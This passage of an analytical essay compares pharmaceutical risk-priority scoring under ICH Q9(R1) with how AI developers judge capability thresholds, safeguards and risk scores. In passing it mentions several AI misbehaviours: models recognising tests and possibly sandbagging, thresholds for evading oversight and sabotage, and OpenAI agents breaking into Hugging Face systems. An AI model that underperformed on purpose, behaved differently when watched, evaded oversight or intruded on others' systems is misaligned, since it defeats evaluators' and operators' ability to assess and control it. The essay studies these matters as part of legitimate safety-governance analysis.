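This is close to what many critics of RPNs recommend, and it would prevent some of the worst mistakes. For example, the wrong drug in a vial scored 10 × 4 × 1 = 40 because the team trusted a scanner. A cut-off of 100 would not require anyone to act, but ICH's second point would require the company to reduce the risk because its severity is 10.

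The same example shows why being careful near a cut-off isn't enough. That advice works for a score of 96 or 105, where people already suspect that the difference means little. But if the team overestimated the scanner, a score of 40 is far too low despite being nowhere near 100, and only the severity rule or a sceptical colleague will catch an error like that.

Another slide is stricter: if a company uses cut-offs to decide which risks are acceptable, it should justify them and give them "a clear scientific basis". Taken literally, this would rule out most RPN cut-offs. A company can give a scientific reason for rejecting stoppers that leak more than a certain amount, but it is hard to think of one for acting on a score of 100 and not on a 96, because neither number measures anything.

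However, ICH doesn't say on these slides that multiplying ordinal ratings is invalid. It treats the RPN as a reasonable tool that people rely on too much. It also attributes the problem to subjectivity, though much of it is a scoring artifact. A company that followed all the advice on bias would have better ratings but could still multiply them as before.

### What the guideline leaves alone

The guideline's own description of scoring tools has barely changed. The annex on tools in the European Medicines Agency's published text still includes the scoring version of FMEA. It also describes "risk ranking and filtering", in which a company combines several factors into one score and can then use cut-offs to fit the ranking to "management or policy objectives". This falls well short of a clear scientific basis, and a company could cite the annex to defend an arbitrary cut-off despite the criticism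 in the slides.

EFPIA complained that the draft had very little on scoring, even though scoring models that companies design for themselves can cause trouble when misused. The European Industrial Pharmacists Group (EIPG) wanted guidance for each tool on how to define scales and set acceptance limits. ICH added neither this guidance nor more on scoring to the annex, so the guideline attributes subjectivity to poorly designed scales without describing a well-designed one. Hospital pharmacists, by contrast, asked ICH to add the RPN formula to the main text, but ICH did not.

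Because the annexes had changed so little, ICH left its 2006 training slides on the tools on its website, according to *The ICH Q9 Briefing Package*. It replaced them only in March 2026, as NSF's *ICH updated and expanded Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management Briefing Pack* (2026) reports. By then, companies had had the revision's new official advice on bias for about three years. The new slides discuss the disadvantages of FMEA as well as its advantages, and *ICH Q9 Training Package updated* mentions new slides on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses estimated probabilities.

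A more basic gap is that the revised guideline doesn't define subjectivity. Ziaie, Greene and Lipa criticised this omission, counting ten uses of the word in the revised guideline and none in the 2005 version. Several organisations had asked for a definition during the consultation. LFB, a French manufacturer, proposed "discussions and/or decisions taken with neither rationale, nor relevant data, nor scientific knowledge". Under that definition, two experts who studied the same data and chose scores of 2 and 8 would both be objective, as long as each gave a reason.

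A company can follow most of ICH's advice, such as writing a clear risk question or testing a camera, without defining subjectivity. But it needs a definition to find out whether its assessments have become less subjective. If subjectivity means variation between assessors, the company can have two teams rate the same faults and compare the results. If it means a lack of written reasons, the company will count the blank boxes on its worksheets, and could report great progress even if its teams disagree as much as before.

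EMA's record of the consultation also shows that ISPE criticized the draft for not mentioning the sources of subjectivity, and named competing interests as the main one. The final text mentions bias but still not competing interests. This omission matters because most of ICH's procedure protects team members from each other. Working alone and voting anonymously help a technician who disagrees with a manager, but they do much less if the whole team wants the batch to ship. Asking for evidence and refusing credit for unproven controls are better protection in that case, provided someone outside the team checks.

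Many other comments asked for examples, especially of different levels of formality. Takeda and the PPTA wanted a matrix of them. But a guideline for every kind of medicine, used by regulators as well as companies, arguably can't prescribe much detail. EFPIA itself noted that some readers would find the existing text on formality too detailed and others would find it helpful. ICH compromised by putting the detail in the slides, which are easier to update. However, much of the advice in the slides is to "consider" things, which a company can do without changing its practice.

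### Is there evidence that it has worked?

ICH hoped that less subjective assessments would lead to fewer defects and recalls. No study since the revision seems to have tested this or checked whether teams that follow the new advice give more consistent ratings. The slides on subjectivity come with a case study about a company dealing with serious inspection findings about its data integrity. The case study illustrates the advice but doesn't compare the company with one that did things differently.

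The evidence from 2024 to 2026 is mostly about adoption. At the 2025 conference panel where regulators criticised cut-offs, the organisers asked the audience how their companies were implementing Q9(R1). According to *Critical Deficiencies Undermine QRM Effectiveness*, the two most common answers were "No formal process, updating organically" and "Driven by corporate initiative", and a review of gaps in existing procedures was a close third. When asked about the biggest obstacle, 33 people chose the shift in mindset to managing risks proactively.

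People who attend a session on risk management are probably more interested in it than most, so the wider industry may be further behind. "Updating organically" could mean that companies improve each assessment when it comes up for review, which would be reasonable, or that they have changed little. Either way, many assessments from before 2023 are probably still in use, and any effect on defects would take years to show.

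ICH also surveys whether regulators have implemented its guidelines and adhere to them. According to GMP Publishing's *ICH: Report of 2024 Implementation Survey*, 19 regulators and 26 companies took part in 2024, and the results were generally good. But the survey doesn't measure whether the factories those regulators inspect still guess their occurrence ratings.

Inspectors' views are less encouraging. According to ISPE's *Regulatory Digest Q1 2026* (2026), serious quality defects persist despite years of training, but the digest is introducing the article about the same 2025 panel, so it adds no independent evidence. In summer 2026, International Pharmaceutical Industry was still reporting concerns from Kevin O'Donnell, who led the revision, about persistent weaknesses in practice. He has no obvious reason to play down the revision's success. But these general impressions don't show whether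 assessments have improved since 2023 from a poor starting point.

The rules are also still changing. *General Regulatory Update* (Neary, 2026), a May 2026 presentation from the Irish regulator, listed a revision of the first chapter of the EU's manufacturing guide to reflect Q9(R1). Because that chapter is part of the EU's manufacturing rules, the new version may put more pressure on companies than the guideline has so far.

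A European pilot programme running from March 2026 to March 2027 may provide some inspection evidence. *The Implementation of ICH Q12 in the EEA* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes it as a set of inspections of how effective companies' quality systems are. Those systems include risk management, so inspectors may well see how companies now justify their ratings. However, the programme is part of the work on a different guideline, and without similar inspections from before 2023, it would be hard to credit any good results to the revision.

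## How much judgement goes into deciding that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

AI developers usually decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards by describing a dangerous ability and judging whether the model has it. They rarely multiply ratings, as they would to calculate a risk priority number. But someone still has to interpret the description, choose the tests, work out what the results mean and make a final ruling, and careful people can disagree at each step.

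### What the thresholds require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists four capability thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, automated research, and misaligned models (ones whose goals differ from what people intended) in positions of trust. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, sets levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and the ability to evade oversight.

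OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for cyberattacks.

Here are some of the operative words, with the evidence that would come closest to settling each.

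| Threshold | Operative words | Most decisive evidence | Room for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | A trial in which novices try harmless versions of the steps, with and without the model | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, automated research | "fully substitute for" all its research scientists and engineers | Running the company's research without them | How far success on smaller tasks carries over |
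| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Working attacks on a range of such systems, without human help | How many is "many", and which systems count |
| Google, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A comparison of the harm from attacks with and without the model | Who would attack, how often, and what counts as severe |

OpenAI's wording describes something people can watch a model do. Google's is closer to a risk threshold, so it is more relevant to safety but harder to test.

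OpenAI's lower cyber level, High, is less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating" work, since AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. It considers the Critical threshold extremely high.

Companies also measure help against different baselines. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's is a world with only the best models of 2023. Google would therefore count any useful help that those older models already gave an attacker, but Anthropic wouldn't. Their assessors could reach different verdicts on the same model even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

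Adding detail to a threshold reduces the judgement needed to apply it, but can't remove it. For example, Anthropic explains in footnotes that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars, and that the "small number" of specialists it could do without means something like hundreds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even more detailed. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the research staff at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons connected with automation.

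According to Anthropic's (2026) log of updates, readers of version 3.0 noticed that this doubling could refer to either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, released in April, that it meant the speed of progress. The policy now includes an example in which, each year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold growth. Doubling the speed would fit two years of this growth into one, resulting in 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

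To apply the rule, an analyst has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Suppose one analyst puts normal growth at ninefold a year and another at sevenfold. The first would need to see 81-fold growth (9 × 9) and the second only 49-fold (7 × 7), so they would disagree about a year with 60-fold growth. They would also have to agree on what caused the growth. Anthropic says the link to automation must be "likely" in one sentence and "plausible" in the next, which are very different standards of proof.

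Google's threshold for accelerating AI research applies when a model "has been used" to substantially speed up progress compared with historical rates. Applying it requires less guesswork about the future, but a model can only cross the threshold after the acceleration has happened.

### From a test score to a ruling

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone else may get better results from the model. In a review of the first year of its safety framework, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

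The way assessors count successes can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One assessor could honestly report 20% and another 89%. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success, and the lower one if a single failure would expose the attacker.

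A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs of this than in the previous version. Scores on some biology tests had fallen slightly. Mowshowitz is generally worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but doesn't treat the lower scores as strong evidence of it. Another assessor might, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine who is right.

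Deciding in advance which tests count makes it harder for a company to pick whichever result supports its preferred answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for particular thresholds separately from "additional informational assessments". This separation helps only if the company sorts the tests before it sees the scores.

Google uses alert thresholds to flag models before they reach a dangerous level. These thresholds may draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches one, Google's staff assess how close the model is to the dangerous level. If they decide that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. The previous version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggested extra assessments in this situation and didn't mention updating the threshold, though an update could be a sensible way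 to correct one that was badly placed.

The last step is deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, internal specialists write the risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether it is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies how likely a crossing must be before the company has to declare one.

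### Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of rules that required a set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a corresponding level of ability. In a post on February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was restructuring the policy partly because the preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

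Biology was Anthropic's main example. The company's models passed most of the tests its staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, since answering questions about a pathogen is different from helping a novice grow one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

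When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, activating them for the relevant models in May 2025. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking governments and other companies to act as well.

Anthropic handled AI research differently. Under its old policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

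Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP replaced that threshold and the next one up with a single threshold based on the more demanding of the two, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also stopped committing to an affirmative case.

Anthropic removed a limit just as it was becoming hard to say that its models fell below it, and the timing looks bad. In Anthropic's favour, it didn't rely on its ruling alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though its policy didn't require one. The new policy also has a separate threshold for misaligned models with access to sensitive assets. This applies as soon as it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, which is a much lower bar than automating a job. Still, Anthropic wanted to release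 the model, so an outsider could reasonably discount both its ruling and its later change to the policy.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each danger, Anthropic must assess how much risk remains after its safeguards, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether it meets the safety standard Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic must also give an overall assessment and explain why the benefits justify the risks.

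This question is better than asking whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it takes account of safeguards and allows a more detailed answer, but it is no less subjective. At most thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't lead to catastrophe, and it recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. People will disagree about whether an argument is strong, just as they disagreed under the old rules about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

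### OpenAI's ruling on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, but the announcement contained no scores.

A model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High.

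The ruling had consequences even though it expressed a doubt. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being watched. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold at that point. (OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, but mainly because of a separate incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

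By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, which had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It even discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.
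- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and far more informative than a quiz about hacking, but it doesn't match the definition word for word. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, so somebody had to decide that these represented "many" critical systems. Experts led some of the work, and OpenAI didn't explain how much they guided the model. In its summary of the threshold, OpenAI wrote that Astra works without a person "guiding each step", a weaker requirement than "without human intervention".

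A strict reader could therefore have required attacks against more systems and rated Astra only High. OpenAI's broader reading seems wiser. A model that can break into a hardened browser is already dangerous, and waiting for proof that it can break into many other systems would defeat the purpose of a warning. The ruling also went against OpenAI's interests, since the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, so it probably didn't choose this reading for convenience.

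OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after declaring it Critical. The release depended on another judgement, that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For requests that Astra did not refuse, OpenAI had other defences, including automatic monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities.

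OpenAI did not say what figure would have been too low, so it is unclear whether 91.5% is enough when combined with those defences. It published much more about whether Astra had the ability than about how it decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, although the release depended on both.

In November, OpenAI rated both versions of its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. Mowshowitz doubted that either model should be rated Critical for biology, but wasn't certain.

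### What a yes-or-no threshold does to the evidence

Ability usually grows gradually, but a capability threshold divides models into two groups. GPT-6.2 Astra was judged to have reached High for self-improvement and Sol was judged not to have, but their abilities in that area could be nearly equal or far apart. Risk matrices have the same problem, known as range compression. A model just short of several thresholds could be more dangerous than one just past a single threshold.

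A threshold also gives a company a result to aim for. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that its models had reached a higher level, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Drug manufacturers face the same temptation when lowering an occurrence rating from 3 to 2 would bring a score below the cut-off. Uncertainty about AI capabilities makes it easier for a company to choose the answer that suits it without being dishonest.

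Intermediate levels can reduce these problems. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, so a model can now trigger lighter measures earlier. But this adds another boundary that people can dispute, because the tracked level for weapons covers harm that is "significant but not severe".

Google's policy is to compare each update with the last version that it fully assessed. If it compared each update with the one before, a model could become much more capable through a series of small changes without ever triggering a new assessment.

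A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores can't be used to tell them apart. Two models that both score 100% on ExploitBench could differ greatly in ability, just as 2,000 deaths and 10 million deaths share the top band of a risk matrix. Harder tests help, but perhaps not for long. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest cyber test of the UK's AI Security Institute in five hours. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

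When a new test replaces a saturated one, scores on the two aren't comparable. OpenAI dealt with this by also testing the previous model on its 20 new flaws. A 20-item test is also imprecise. If a model solved 14 items, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. That imprecision matters little when the gap between two models is very large, but it would make a 70% cut-off almost meaningless.

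Developers also redefine thresholds as their models approach them. Besides revising its threshold for automated research, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". Eleven days after the first ruling on Astra, OpenAI announced plans to revise its framework. Google made its policy stricter by turning an illustrative level for models that can evade oversight into a working rule, but it also dropped a higher level for models that can evade oversight even when monitored.

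Some revisions to threshold definitions are desirable, because people learn what a dangerous ability looks like as models approach it. But a revision can also change the verdict on a model that hasn't changed, which is a scoring artifact. A company could show whether this has happened by judging the same model under the old and new definitions and publishing both results. If the verdict is the same, there is little reason to worry about the company's motive for the revision.

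### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

An ordinary threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks a model is dangerous. If the tests are inconclusive, the model is treated as below the threshold. A "cannot rule out" rule reverses this, so the company must add safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A "cannot rule out" rule gives companies more reason to test. Under an ordinary rule, a company that runs few tests will find few dangers and can carry on. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the same company may have to pay for safeguards that good tests could have shown to be unnecessary. ICH similarly advises drug manufacturers not to count a control as reducing risk if nobody has tested it. This incentive to test is the best feature of the "cannot rule out" rule, and arguably a good enough reason to prefer the rule for severe harms.

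However, the rule still needs a cut-off. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so an assessor has to decide how small a probability is small enough. Suppose a company would lose 1 unit by adding unnecessary safeguards, and society would lose 50 if a dangerous ability went unnoticed. If the probability that the model has the ability is *p*, the expected loss is 50*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. Adding them is better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%).

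If missing the danger would do only 5 units of harm, the same calculation gives 1/6, or about 17%. Two people who both estimate the probability at 10% could therefore reach opposite rulings because they disagree about the stakes. OpenAI didn't publish the probability behind its August ruling, so nobody outside the company can tell what standard it used or check whether it applies the same one to its next model.

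Google has built the rule into the definition of a threshold. A model reaches Google's level for stealth and situational awareness if, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Whether a model meets this definition depends on what the company knows as well as what the model can do. The same model could cross the threshold when researchers discover that a test is unreliable, then drop below it after they run a better one. Two developers could also reach different conclusions about identical models because one had tested more thoroughly.

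That is fine if people understand the ruling as a decision to be careful, but it is misleading if they treat it as a measurement. Drug manufacturers risk the same confusion when they raise a rating because of uncertainty. OpenAI avoided it by announcing first that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, and only later that Astra had it. Simply labelling Astra "Critical" in August would have hidden the difference between those two findings.

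The rule also becomes less useful once models pass all the easy tests, as Anthropic found in biology. A company may then be unable to rule out the danger for any new model. Every new model gets the stricter safeguards, which may be right, but the rule no longer helps identify which models deserve the most concern.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five frameworks and argue that the whole approach assumes more knowledge than anyone has. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, but it gives only the three writers' own views. They believe that building superintelligent AI with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so they start from a much more pessimistic position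 than the developers.

One of their main complaints is that developers treat test results as if they were the model's actual capabilities. They rewrite passages from the frameworks to show the missing doubt. For example, where Google wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". They also object that the frameworks make little or no allowance for false negatives, where a test misses an ability the model has.

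Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests miss the ability in one case out of ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. Google's current policy treats the risk from a model as acceptable if its assessment indicates that it has reached no threshold. A 4% chance might be acceptable for some abilities, but surely not for one that could kill millions of people, and the policy doesn't distinguish between them.

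Collman and colleagues also object that developers guard against a list of dangers they can foresee without estimating the total risk, which includes the dangers they have missed. Oil companies, by contrast, have procedures for finding "unknown" risks after accidents and near misses and adding them to the known ones. The critics want developers to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate, detect, or guard against a dangerous ability, even if the numbers are guesses. They suspect companies avoid this because honest estimates would look terrible.

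The critics judged frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all replaced theirs since. Overconfidence is now less of a problem. It would be hard to accuse Anthropic of false certainty after it described its own thresholds as ambiguous, or OpenAI after it acted on a capability it couldn't confirm. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also include an overall assessment of risk, though the policy doesn't require a probability.

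The complaint about the list of dangers still applies, because none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which OpenAI considered serious enough to halt some of its work on Astra. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously been assessing cyber operations without a formal threshold, and that the restructured policy dropped them without giving a reason. They suggest the company may think these attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. That could be correct, but it means that two leading developers disagree about whether the ability belongs on the list. Better tests can't settle that disagreement, just as a better scoring scale wouldn't have led anyone to the nitrosamine impurities in medicines.

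Developers have a reasonable case for keeping thresholds flexible. Anthropic argues that the technology changes too quickly for it to specify far in advance which tests will matter or which safeguards will work. Its experience supports this, since tests that once seemed demanding soon became easy. Thresholds have also led companies to improve their safeguards and security. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biology questions, and OpenAI's framework gave it a reason to tighten security around Astra within days. The companies might not have taken these steps if they had waited for a precise estimate of the total risk.

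But a company can stay flexible about evidence, and admit that it will need new tests next year, while still publishing how likely it thinks it is that today's model has crossed a threshold. The critics' demand for numbers is most convincing here, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold must already have some view of that probability. The demand is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought of, where any estimate would depend almost entirely on who made it.

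Williams and Freund judged Anthropic's restructuring on more practical grounds. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. They later became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and the old policy had a clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it wouldn't honor, and they valued the extra information in the Risk Reports. They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguards.

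Their argument implies that a company has a strong reason to avoid ruling that a model has crossed a threshold when the ruling could force it to pause. Removing the pause makes an honest ruling easier, but it also means that less depends on the ruling. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Anthropic must still obtain an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. Unless the Trust requests one, if Anthropic concludes that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to let outsiders check that conclusion.

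## Do the likelihood and severity ratings in AI frameworks produce the same artifacts?

Most AI developers rely on capability thresholds, but a few also rate how likely and how severe a harm would be. NVIDIA combines these ratings into a single number. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which applies from August 2025. NVIDIA wasn't developing any frontier models when it published the paper, but it intended the method to cover new abilities in the models it does make. The method has most of the faults of the risk priority number (RPN), plus a serious one that the RPN doesn't have.

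### NVIDIA's score out of 64

For each hazard, a team rates five attributes and calculates:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket stands for severity and the second for what NVIDIA calls observability. These are the possible ratings:

| Attribute | Lowest | Between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability (1) | Low (2) or medium (3) | High probability (4) |
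| Duration | Transient (0.5) | Intermittent (1) | Permanent (2) |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative (0.5) | Rapid (1) | Instantaneous (2) |
| Detectability | Easily detectable (0.5) | Hard to detect (1) | Latent faults (2) |
| Predictability | Localized (0.5) | Uniform (1) | Random (2) |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1), for a hazard with the lowest rating on every factor, to 64 (4 × 4 × 4), for one with the highest.

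The number of people a hazard harms doesn't affect the severity bracket. Suppose a user follows a model's bad chemistry advice and a flask explodes, killing one person. The harm is permanent and instantaneous, so severity is 2 + 2 = 4. If a terrorist instead uses a model's help to release a pathogen that spreads over several months and kills a million people, the harm is permanent but gradual, so severity is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, lower than for the explosion. Even a severity scale with an open top band wouldn't rank a million deaths below one.

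It is also unclear whether the duration rating refers to the misuse or to the resulting harm. Simkin and colleagues suggest shortening a hazard by rolling a model back to an earlier version or withdrawing it. This would shorten the time in which people can misuse the model, but it wouldn't undo any deaths. Two teams might therefore score the same facts differently because one rates how long the misuse lasts and the other rates how long the harm lasts.

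Rare catastrophes do badly for another reason. If a team rates a hazard's probability as very low, the score can't exceed 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, a quarter of the maximum, even if the hazard has the worst rating on everything else. A highly likely hazard that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2). And some trivial faults score higher. Imagine a chatbot that often gives passengers the wrong bus times for a few minutes:

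4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 20

This fault is highly likely, transient, instantaneous, hard to detect and uniform, so it outranks every catastrophe with a very low probability.

The cause is range compression in the frequency ratings, where "high" counts only four times as much as "very low". NVIDIA's rating table doesn't attach probabilities to these words, but if "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "high" meant 50%, the true ratio would be 5,000. Adding ordinal ratings inside the brackets causes a similar problem. A permanent, gradual hazard gets 2.5 for severity and an intermittent, rapid one gets 2, but if NVIDIA had numbered the three levels 1, 2 and 3, both would get 4.

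### An example that can't occur

The ratings can combine in 324 ways but produce only 36 different scores. Just four of these are in the top half of the scale: 36, 40, 48 and 64.

An example in NVIDIA's template for recording risks gives a score of 49 to a model that could spread disinformation, but the only possible score between 40 and 64 is 48. Reaching 49 would require half-point ratings, as in 4 × 3.5 × 3.5, which the scale doesn't have. Perhaps somebody typed in a plausible number to show how the form works. The error is harmless in itself, though it suggests that nobody checked the example against the formula.

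In NVIDIA's example, three controls lower the score to 5: blocking toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, limiting how fast people can use the model to slow the onset, and adding a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect.

Take 48 as the starting point, since 49 is impossible. Leave duration and predictability alone, because none of the three controls affects them. A team can then reach 5 only if the prompt filter lowers the frequency from "high probability" to "very low probability", the full length of the scale. For example:

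| | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 48 |
| **After** | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 5 |

If the filter reduced the frequency only to "medium", the residual score would be 15, three times as high. A larger reduction is a lot to assume, especially when the people sending the prompts are trying to get past the filter. NVIDIA tells teams to judge each control by its effect on the ratings, which is better than counting controls. But the template has no space for the evidence behind that judgement, so a reader can't tell whether anyone tested the filter. O'Donnell and Kartoglu found the same weakness in drug companies that claimed credit for controls without the evidence to support it.

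### Are relative scores good enough?

Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA partly answer this by arguing that, because people perceive risk differently, the exact quantity of each risk "does not provide much insight". They consider it far more valuable to understand how perceived risk compares across models and types of risk, so that engineers can make better trade-offs.

This answers the complaint about 49 well, because a one-point difference doesn't matter if nobody takes the numbers literally. It also works when a team compares one hazard before and after adding a control. If only the frequency rating changes, and the team has judged it correctly, the score at least moves in the right direction.

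However, the reply doesn't address the pandemic and bus-time examples, where the relative levels are wrong. NVIDIA wants a common scale so that it can compare different kinds of risk, such as weapons and discrimination. The scores are least reliable for these comparisons, because such hazards are likely to differ in how many people they affect, which the formula leaves out, and in probability, which it compresses.

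NVIDIA also uses a simpler method earlier, during the design phase. A team rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the model's overall rating. A model that can do a wide variety of undefined things gets a 5 even if its intended use is entertainment. If the ratings were multiplied instead, the low rating for entertainment would reduce the total.

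This preliminary rating determines which approvals are required. At level 5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment. At level 4, a business unit leader must approve it. At level 3, engineers document the safeguards and test results and review them periodically. At the two lowest levels, they only document the test results.

Taking the highest rating is a much better rule for severe risks. A team can't offset a dangerous capability with low ratings on the other criteria, and renumbering the levels doesn't change the outcome as long as NVIDIA renumbers all three criteria the same way. NVIDIA also doesn't let teams lower the initial rating by citing ordinary safeguards. Teams can lower it by using technical restrictions to limit the model to conditions in which they have tested it, which is reasonable because the restrictions change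 what the model can be used for.

The screen gives every frontier model a 5, so it can't show which of them is most dangerous. Its results also depend heavily on where NVIDIA places each capability. The list puts "molecule discovery" at level 3, along with healthcare, so a specialised model that designs drug molecules and runs on request could get a 3 overall, which doesn't trigger either of the higher approvals. Such a model may also be able to design poisons, and Simkin and colleagues themselves suggest adapting an existing benchmark to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. They accept that such a simple method has problems with reliability, but consider it a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power used in training.

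### Cohere's ratings in words

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, rates likelihood and severity without numbers. Its framework, Cohere (2025), includes a chart of four potential harms, which it describes as illustrative:

| Potential harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination when summarising job applicants' CVs | High | High |
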